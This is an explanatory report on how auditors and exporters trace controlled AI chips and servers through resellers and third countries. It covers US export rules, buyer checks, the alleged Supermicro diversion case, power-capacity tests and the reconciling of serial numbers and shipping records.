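# Auditing AI Chips and Computing Power That Pass Through Third-Country Intermediaries

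## What is controlled, who handles it and what an audit must establish

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful ones to China. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted country or buyer must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. Many chips reach their users through server builders, distributors, resellers and cloud companies, many of which operate in countries other than the United States and China. An audit must find out where the chips went, who has them and how they are being used, and then check whether the rules allowed it.

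### The goods and the rules

An AI chip needs other components to work, so a server builder mounts it in a computer with ordinary processors, memory and network links. Inspectors usually see the finished machine, called an AI server. One common server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a newer design fills a rack with 72 of the later B200 chips.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 2 × 990 × 8 is approximately its rating of 15,832. A rack of 72 B200s has a TPP of about 2.6 million, equal to about 164 H100s. One missing rack is therefore as serious as about 20 missing servers with eight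 H100s each.

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage". Over the next year, BIS saw Chinese entities using third countries to divert or obtain restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Its rules of 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later, extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rules also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it operates.

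In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the broader AI Diffusion Rule issued that January. The rule that formally replaced it, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients that have a US headquarters or parent. It also restricts foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

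Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*News and Updates*, 2026), so the controls are not a flat ban. A chip's location, whether in a Chinese data centre or in Malaysia, therefore doesn't by itself establish whether the rules were followed. A Malaysian firm could have legally imported a server without a licence in March 2026, but would need one to sell the same server to another Malaysian firm that December. An auditor must first use the date, the chip model and the parties to work out what the rules permitted, then examine what happened.

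### From designer to remote customer

Nvidia designs the chips and sells most of them to other businesses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways customers can get them. Some buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete machines from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They supply the many resellers around the world, which are mostly smaller firms.

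On the longest of these routes, a chip passes from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and then the owner of a data centre, who installs the server and switches it on. Freight forwarders and warehouses hold the goods along the way without owning them. A remote customer may then rent the computing power over the internet.

The licence paperwork has a box for most of these roles. Under BIS's definitions for licence applicants, the purchaser is the party abroad that makes the deal, an intermediate consignee is an agent that takes possession of the goods to pass them along, and the ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives them. The end user is the person who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. One company can fill several of these roles, but a forwarding agent or other intermediary can never be the end user. If a form names a freight company as end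 user, an auditor can therefore identify the error from the form alone.

Suppose that in early 2026 a builder in California sells a server to a reseller in Singapore. This is an export. The reseller then sells the server to a data centre company in Malaysia, which is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. Finally, the Malaysian company sells it to a second firm in the same city. The EAR also cover this sale, as a transfer (in-country), even though the server stays in Malaysia.

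An in-country transfer can also happen without anyone selling or moving the hardware. Suppose the first Malaysian company keeps the server, which had been running a local bank's software, and starts training models on it for a Chinese developer. The end use, meaning what the machine is for, has changed. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) described an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. The current definition, in BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, dates from 2016 and is "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. The November 2026 rule relies on that wording. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even when the data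 centre operator had no part in importing the hardware.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised place, user or use. It includes shipping a controlled server to Shenzhen without a licence. It also includes an unlicensed sale to a company in Kuala Lumpur with a parent in Beijing, even though the server never enters China.

### Why the maker loses sight of the goods

The 2015 guidance from BIS states that a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners resell it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a controlled chip also stays controlled when it is built into a foreign-made server. A reseller in Singapore has legal duties under the EAR, just as Nvidia does.

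Each seller knows its own buyer's name and delivery address, the price, and whatever the buyer has declared about its plans. The invoice for the next sale is in a different company's files, often under a different country's law. If a distributor supplies fifty resellers and each of those has twenty customers, there are a thousand end users, and the distributor has met none of them. The server builder is one step further back, and Nvidia is one step behind that.

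At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the oversight of export controls on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* quotes him as placing the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow the export controls but has very little visibility once they resell the systems.

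Avellar and Grunewald also find the supply chain complicated, and unlike a chief executive under investigation, they have no stake in saying so. They judge that following the full paper trail of every chip is not feasible, because it would require direct access to foreign companies' records and possibly inspections abroad, which may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. They also point out that Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. The firms with the most resources to trace a chip are therefore often not liable when it disappears.

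Distance along the chain is only part of the problem. Huang also testified about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer whose shipments Nvidia had looked into, including by visiting a data centre site in Malaysia. Servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Huang told the committee that Nvidia came to have the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia could not account for every box, even though it knew the customer and had staff at the site. It put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but the Justice Department is still investigating.

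### Where, who and what for

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. They divide it into end location (where the chip is), end user (who has it) and end use (what it is used for). A chip can pass one of these checks and fail another, so confirming its location leaves much of the audit still to do. Location is a physical fact, but findings about the user and the use depend largely on what people write down.

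An inspector who checks only where a server is located can miss a licence requirement. If the server belongs to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, it may be exactly where the shipping papers say it is, but the sale has required a licence since 17 November 2023 because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Exporters became unsure of this after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and Crowell & Moring (2026) report that the agency issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement still stood.

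A genuine buyer with clean ownership and a real business can still sell half its servers six months after delivery. A check of the buyer's identity before the sale would correctly have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as a useful screen before export but rule them out as a way of monitoring what happens later.

The third question is the hardest to settle by inspecting hardware. For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders might have bought a few hundred AI servers from an authorised reseller before the November 2026 rule and installed them in a data centre in southern Malaysia, where it had promised to put them. An inspector who checked the serial numbers would find every machine in place. But an engineer in Shenzhen could log in, upload code and training data, run the servers for six weeks and download the finished model. The chips would not have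 moved or changed owner, so the inspector's report would be accurate even though a company that could not have bought the chips had full use of them.

For years, Chinese companies could not buy the best AI chips, but renting time on them was, or at least appeared to be, legal. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China, though National Law Review notes that companies had little reason to smuggle chips when they could rent access to them. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered cases in which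 a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, an interpretation that surprised much of the industry.

The example also shows that the EAR's term "end user" fits rented computing power poorly. The term was written for goods, on the assumption that whoever receives a machine also uses it. When computing power is rented, one party holds the chips and another uses them, so an auditor must identify both. The purpose can matter even when both are known. Under the November 2026 rule, a Shenzhen retailer may rent capacity without a licence for a system that only recommends products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. If the same retailer wanted to rent a large amount of capacity to train a chatbot, the data centre would first need a licence. An auditor could distinguish the two uses only from the data centre's customer and usage records.

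Usage records cover only machines that are plugged in. A cloud company that took delivery of 400 servers can produce flawless logs for 300, and an auditor could not tell from the logs that the other 100 exist. Finding the discrepancy requires counting the servers and comparing the total with a delivery record.

### The order of the checks

That dependence largely determines the order of the checks. Checks on the buyer and resellers come first, before the sale, when the seller can still refuse and there are no chips to recover. Serial numbers and shipping records come next, to establish the chain of custody, the documented sequence of holders from the factory to the end user. These records are weak evidence alone because people can forge documents, but they give inspectors a list of the chips that should be in a building. Inspectors need that list before they can count the chips on site and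 verify that they are the right ones.

Between visits, trusted computers at known sites can help check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to respond, because the delay limits how far away it can be. An odd reading is a reason to send the inspectors back. This method works only once the chip is installed and running, so it would not have helped with Megaspeed's unopened boxes.

After checking the hardware, an auditor turns to the customers who rent it, and then to the work they do on it. Avellar and Grunewald give their lowest effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, alongside document checks, but they argue that even a check people can evade is worth having if evading it takes effort or money. Software, chip-design tools and the files that make up an AI model have no crate to open or serial number to read, so an auditor can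 examine only the user and the use.

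## Checking the buyer and the resellers before the sale

How hard a seller has to look at a buyer depends on what the law will hold it responsible for later.

### What the seller answers for

A US company breaks the rules if it ships a controlled chip without a required licence, but its liability for someone else's later resale depends on "knowledge". Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who strongly suspects that a customer in Bangkok will forward its servers to Shenzhen, and decides not to ask, has knowledge in the legal sense.

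In practice the standard works through red flags, which are signs of possible diversion. An exporter who encounters a red flag has a duty to inquire, and Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters can't escape this duty by "self-blinding", or arranging not to see the relevant information. In the background to a rule for chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) said that the seller must investigate and ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination. If the answers don't resolve the red flag, the seller should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

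Foreign resellers can also be liable, because US export controls still apply to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict someone and then get them into custody. A small reseller with no American assets may not worry much about either. The US seller has more to lose, which gives it a reason to check buyers but also a reason to stop checking once its records show no obvious problems.

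National Law Review (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS now expects companies supplying foreign data centres to obtain and keep records of the checks those data centres make on their own customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has a red flag to resolve before shipping.

### The check, from the name to the building

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller first confirms that the buyer is a registered company, that its address is real and its telephone number works, and that the person signing the order has the authority to do so. The date of registration also matters. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with exporting AI chips through a California company, ALX Solutions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the owners of ALX Solutions had formed it 20 days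 after BIS began requiring licences for those chips.

The seller next looks for the buyer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and the headquarters of its ultimate parent, because a Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement wherever the buyer is. Avellar and Grunewald recommend specialised platforms that search corporate filings for links to restricted organisations. The seller then compares these names with the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Screening a name takes seconds, but it finds only organisations that BIS already knows about, so it will miss a company formed last month.

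The next step is to ask whether the purchase fits the buyer's business. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with smuggling AI chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry. The defendants allegedly used fake contracts to show that the chips were for users in Malaysia and Thailand. The company's name suggests a real estate business, which was reason enough to question an order for AI chips.

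Payments and delivery instructions may not match the order form. ALX allegedly listed freight forwarders as final recipients and took money from companies not named on the shipping papers. In a separate investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, one defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Checking payments is useful because the real buyer has to pay somehow. But a careful smuggler can send the money through the front company's own account, so a matching name on the transfer is only weak evidence that the named buyer is the real one.

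Finally, the seller checks the site itself, because the buyer's paperwork could describe a building that doesn't exist. BIS issued guidance on chip diversion in May 2025, and Morrison Foerster report that it identified a lack of power, cooling or space for the claimed installation as a sign of risk.

All these checks work best against a buyer that barely exists. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an attempt in October 2023 to buy servers for a supposed user in Thailand. The California company that made the chips for 600 of those servers reviewed the order in early February 2024 and tried but failed to verify the end user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 one of the accused allegedly tried again on behalf of a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming the company as the end user of 500 servers. That sale also fell through. Fortune (2026) reported in May that prosecutors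 had until June to decide on formal charges in the case.

A company with an office, employees and an announced data centre is much harder to screen out.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the server builder Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

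In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as though for the company's own use. According to prosecutors, Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

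*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, cites people familiar with the matter who identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON of anything, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment. Bloomberg's sources also named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

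OBON would probably have passed a basic identity check in 2024. It had just announced a data centre project with OneAsia, an established operator, to launch a Thai cloud service called Siam AI. Siam AI, a separate company that says it was not involved in any smuggling, later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand. By 2026, however, the telephone number on OBON's website no longer worked, and the directory in its office lobby didn't list it, although building staff confirmed that its employees worked there.

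Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024, and its rapid growth prompted an audit and a pause in shipments that October. The staff paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, then ordered another review in August. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for that review by filling rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

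Several days after the August visit, BIS asked Supermicro to stop all shipments to Company-1. When Commerce Department inspectors arranged their own visit in December, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

The compliance staff therefore asked sensible questions, including the one about space, but the answers came through people who wanted the sales to continue. Prosecutors accuse Liaw and Chang of getting holds removed. Supermicro had a financial reason to keep the customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the customer supplied one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. A compliance team can't rely on a lease that its own colleagues helped to forge, so it needs to contact the landlord itself. Its holds also need to stay in place until someone outside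 sales agrees to lift them.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but Liaw's part in it remains an allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives Sun's sentencing date as 8 September 2027 and says Chang is still a fugitive, though The Star reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty.

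Supermicro is not a defendant and says it was a victim. An investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*), but the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. A federal grand jury had already subpoenaed its documents in June. The judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that in November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

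Gerut also describes an earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, which reviewed 11 of Supermicro's export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. According to the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already running by then. Eleven transactions are too few to clear a company with many customers, particularly if the reviewers mainly checked whether each sale had the right documents.

### The capacity test

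A seller can test a buyer's story without relying on the buyer's documents. It multiplies the number of chips ordered by the power each needs, then asks where the buyer will get that much electricity.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, they would need:

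80,000 × 1.25 kW = 100,000 kW, or 100 megawatts.

The estimate doesn't need to be precise. Even at one kilowatt per chip, the total is 80 megawatts, and the newer B200s draw more power than the H100s, so 1.25 kilowatts may well be too low.

OBON's known site was far smaller. OneAsia (2024) announced that OBON would install several "4K" clusters of H100 servers at its Bangkok data centre. If "4K" means about 4,000 chips, each cluster would need about 5 megawatts. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (2024) describes a "multi-megawatt" contract, which fits that estimate. OBON would have needed 20 such clusters to use everything it allegedly bought.

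Other data centres in the city had hardly any room for them. Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit* puts Thailand's working data centre capacity at about 350 megawatts in 2024. Bangkok's carrier-neutral colocation sites, which rent space to outside customers, had about 105 megawatts that December. One little-known company would have had to use nearly all of that capacity, or more than a quarter of the national total.

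Supermicro's staff saw the orders one at a time, which would have made this comparison harder than it is with the final total. The table estimates what the test would have shown at three points. It converts sales into chips at the average price implied by Epoch AI's estimate, about $31,000 per chip including the server.

| Sales to Company-1 | Approximate chips | Power needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
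| Nearly $100 million, quarter to June 2024 | 3,200 | 4 MW | Less than one of the clusters OBON announced |
| $510 million, late April to mid-May 2025 | 16,000 | 20 MW | A fifth of Bangkok's colocation capacity |
| $2.5 billion, 2024 to 2025 | 80,000 | 100 MW | Nearly all of Bangkok's colocation capacity |

The customer would have passed the test in June 2024, when its purchases for the quarter roughly matched the data centre it had announced. By May 2025 it was receiving enough servers in about three weeks to need 20 megawatts of power, on top of everything it had already bought. A one-time check of a new customer would have missed this, so the seller has to repeat the test with every large order, using the customer's total purchases to date.

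A buyer can also split its orders among several server builders, so that each one sees a plausible amount. Nvidia supplies all of the builders, so it is better placed to add up the total, but it would need the builders to report who their customers are.

### Telling an honest startup from a front

US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the space for its servers. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that startups can use servers to raise money and secure data centre space, so they may reasonably buy the hardware first. No one has charged Nvidia with helping smugglers, and it says it has followed the rules.

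This argument has some merit. Thailand's investment board approved at least 38 data centre projects in 2025, with a planned capacity of about 2,066 megawatts, according to Mondaq. That is nearly six times the capacity the country had running in 2024. Some honest companies will own servers before they have anywhere to install them, and a seller that refused them all would lose legitimate customers.

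But a red flag is only a reason to ask more questions. Nvidia's reply explains why an honest buyer might fail the capacity test, and the seller still has to find out whether this buyer is honest. Some evidence would be cheap for a real startup to provide and awkward for a front:

- **Power and space.** The landlord and the electricity company can confirm directly to the seller how many megawatts the buyer has reserved, and from what date.
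- **Finance.** If the servers are security for a loan, there is a lender, and the lender will want to know where they are.
- **Other equipment.** A data centre also needs network switches, transformers and cooling. A company with 10,000 servers on order and no cooling contract isn't about to open one.
- **Staged delivery.** The seller can ship enough servers for the space that exists and release the next batch when the first is running.

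Staged delivery is probably the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone's paperwork. A front company that sends its first batch to China can't switch those chips on in Bangkok. Staged delivery also limits the seller's loss to one batch if it has misjudged the customer. An honest startup would have to wait longer for some of its chips, and might pay more for them if chips become scarce.

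The timing of orders is harder to interpret. OBON's imports climbed steeply in April and May 2025, just before the US was due to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand. A smuggler would hurry to beat that deadline, but so would a legitimate company that wanted to avoid months of licensing.

Sellers need to do more than ask the buyer for a lease, as a case in Taiwan illustrates. Prosecutors there charged eight people in August 2026 over the resale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* that Nvidia and Supermicro sent staff to inspect the buyer's site in September 2025. According to the prosecutors, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew that the buyer had passed off a data centre operator's price quotation as a lease, and that the rented area was too small for the servers. He allegedly hid both facts from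 Nvidia's reviewers.

A call to the data centre operator might have exposed the quotation, though perhaps not, since one of the operator's project managers is also among the accused. He denies wrongdoing and compares the operator's role to a landlord's. The pre-sale check had failed, but customs officials, who had no stake in the sale, eventually stopped the last 56 servers on their way out through Japan because the export needed a permit and the application contained false information.

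Under the November 2026 rule, an order from a Thai company like OBON would now need a BIS licence, so an official could also run the capacity test before shipment.

### What a signed end-user statement is worth

Most sales of this kind include an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of the computer supplier Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Outlook India, the indictment, which is still unproven, alleges that servers were bought with false end-user documents and shipped on through Malaysia and Singapore. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before going to a buyer based in China.

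If that account is right, a delivery receipt from Kuala Lumpur would have been genuine, but it would have shown only that the servers reached Malaysia, not whether they stayed there. To test the statement, the seller has to reach the named user through contact details it found independently and ask the user to describe the order. An invented user can't answer, and a real company will be surprised by the question if someone used its name without its knowledge.

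It is worth making the buyer sign a statement about the end user, even though it proves very little on the day of the sale, because a false statement can later support a prosecution. Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, but lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law. Its police have charged four people and four companies over alleged claims that Singapore firms would be the end users of servers bought from suppliers including Dell and Supermicro. Without a declaration about the end user, prosecutors would have had much less evidence.

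### When the intermediary designs the chip

All of these buyers wanted a finished product with a known rating. But a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know exactly what a customer's finished chip can do.

In 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a part made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, inside an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production. Reuters reported that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

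A chip design firm is a plausible customer for a foundry, so checking its line of business would not have raised suspicion, and the foundry had to assess the chip itself. BIS had given foundries a red flag for this in 2023. A chip or assembly with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI processors, was likely to need a licence.

By January 2025 BIS had found several ways around it. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a chip just below the threshold and have a packaging company, which assembles and tests finished chips, build it into something more powerful. Contracts could also prevent the foundry from examining the design files, and even an engineer who could read them might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

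BIS therefore chose measurements that are harder to disguise. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled and obtain a licence to send them anywhere in the world. It can avoid this if BIS has approved the designer or packaging company, or if the designer qualifies as "authorised". Initially, an authorised designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to provide information about the chip, which the foundry passes to BIS. Since April 2026, a designer must also have applied for full approval, and its authorised status expires 180 days after it applies.

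The rule changed who has to produce the evidence. Under the 2023 guidance, the foundry could sell unless it noticed something wrong. Now a customer that BIS doesn't know has to show that its chip is harmless or go through a company that BIS trusts. This is stricter than the rules for server buyers in most countries, and it suits an industry with few foundries and a manageable number of designers. Applying the same approach to every small reseller of AI servers would take far more staff.

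The November 2026 rule tightened the requirements again. National Law Review reports that it removed two of the ways around the presumption for designers in China and other restricted countries, and in Singapore and the four other countries that the rule newly covers. These designers now generally need BIS approval or authorised status themselves, so a packaging company's statement about the finished chip is no longer enough. BIS considers the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters separately, so a Singapore design firm falls under the tighter rule even if its parent is American.

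## Following serial numbers and shipping records

After the sale, an auditor has to rebuild the chain of custody from the records of the companies along the route. Each company that handled a server should have recorded its arrival and departure. The server should be with the last company that recorded its arrival but not its departure.

Following every chip this way isn't feasible, so Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample, much as certification schemes do for sustainable commodities. An accredited auditor, the exporter's own compliance team or BIS could do the tracing. BIS already has the legal authority to review the documents, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

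### What each document proves

People can forge all of these documents, so the third column assumes that each one is genuine.

| Step | Document | What it proves | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Export licence, or the exception the exporter relied on | BIS's rules allowed this quantity to go to these parties | Exporter, BIS |
| Sale | Purchase order and invoice | One company agreed to sell these goods to another at this price | Seller, buyer, customs |
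| Export | Electronic export filing | The exporter told the US government what it was sending, and to whom | Exporter, its forwarder, US agencies |
| Transport | Air waybill, or bill of lading for sea freight | A carrier accepted these packages for this destination | Sender, carrier, recipient, customs |
| Arrival | Warehouse receipt | This many packages reached the warehouse | Warehouse and its client |
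| Installation | Rack inventory | The operator recorded these serial numbers in these racks | Data centre operator |

The auditor first checks that the licence, invoice and export filing agree on the parties, quantity and destination. They then use the transport and warehouse records to check whether the goods moved as the exporter declared.

The export filing is the most useful of these documents to the US government, because BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all look it up. The government keeps the filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons, so a private auditor would need BIS to share them. The filings also cover only goods that leave the United States, so a rack built in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia produces no US filing, even if it is full of controlled chips.

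The general US record-keeping rules don't require the data centre that receives the chips to keep an inventory log. BIS can add up what exporters have shipped to a company over the years, but it can't tell from the total how much the company still has. The maker has the serial numbers, and a well-run data centre should too, but the shipping papers in between may list only the number of boxes.

### A shipment that doesn't add up

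In this invented example, a server maker in California sells 20 servers in March 2026 to a reseller in Singapore, for a customer with a data centre in Malaysia. None of the companies involved has a Chinese parent, so the sale doesn't need a licence at that date.

| Document | Date | Description | Units | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, builder to reseller | 2 March | AI servers | 20 | not given |
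| US export filing | 4 March | AI servers | 20 | 2,600 kg |
| Air waybill, Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur | 5 March | Servers | 20 | 2,600 kg |
| Warehouse receipt, Kuala Lumpur | 7 March | Servers | 20 | not given |
| Air waybill, Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong | 12 March | Computer parts | 12 | 1,560 kg |
| Rack inventory, data centre | 30 March | AI servers | 8 | not given |

The records match as far as the warehouse, but the rack inventory is 12 servers short, which an auditor who stopped at the warehouse would miss. The missing servers may still be in their boxes, since servers often wait weeks to be installed, so the auditor should ask to see the boxes.

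The waybill to Hong Kong makes the innocent explanation much less likely. It doesn't mention servers, but 1,560 kg divided by 12 is 130 kg, exactly what each crate weighed on arrival. Weight is useful to compare because relabeling a crate doesn't change it, and airlines need to know it to load an aircraft safely.

The auditor probably won't have that waybill. The forwarder, the airline and Malaysian customs have copies, but none of them has to give one to a private American auditor. The data centre could also list all 20 serial numbers in its inventory even if the servers weren't there. The auditor's papers would then match, and only a physical count would show that the servers were missing.

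Sometimes a single document contains the mismatch. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, describes an $11 million shipment that flew from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025, addressed to Shanghai Kezhan. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings for storage servers, but gave the product code for computing servers and a price of $264,108 each, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for an empty housing but plausible for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The mismatch doesn't prove what was in the boxes, but it would have been a very good reason to inspect them.

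### The rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg also traced a much larger machine, an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, backwards from its apparent destination. The rack is about two metres tall, holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

The company Shanghai Shuoyao offered a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer's name, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, and a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72. When the reporters asked, Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy.

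Bloomberg published the story on 27 November. At a press conference three days later, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said the company had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). He didn't name the customer and said Gigabyte did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, Gigabyte had sent the rack as a sample unit, with the required export permits and a signed agreement not to divert it.

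The trace shows only that a serial number in a Shanghai loan file matches one in Gigabyte's sales records, but the rack itself was very probably in Shanghai. A borrower could have copied the number from a photograph and pledged a rack it didn't have, but that would have been risky because the bank could send someone to look. An invented number would be very unlikely to match a real GB300 that had gone to Malaysia. Blackwell chips have always needed a US licence to go to China, so unless someone obtained one, the rack's arrival there broke the rules.

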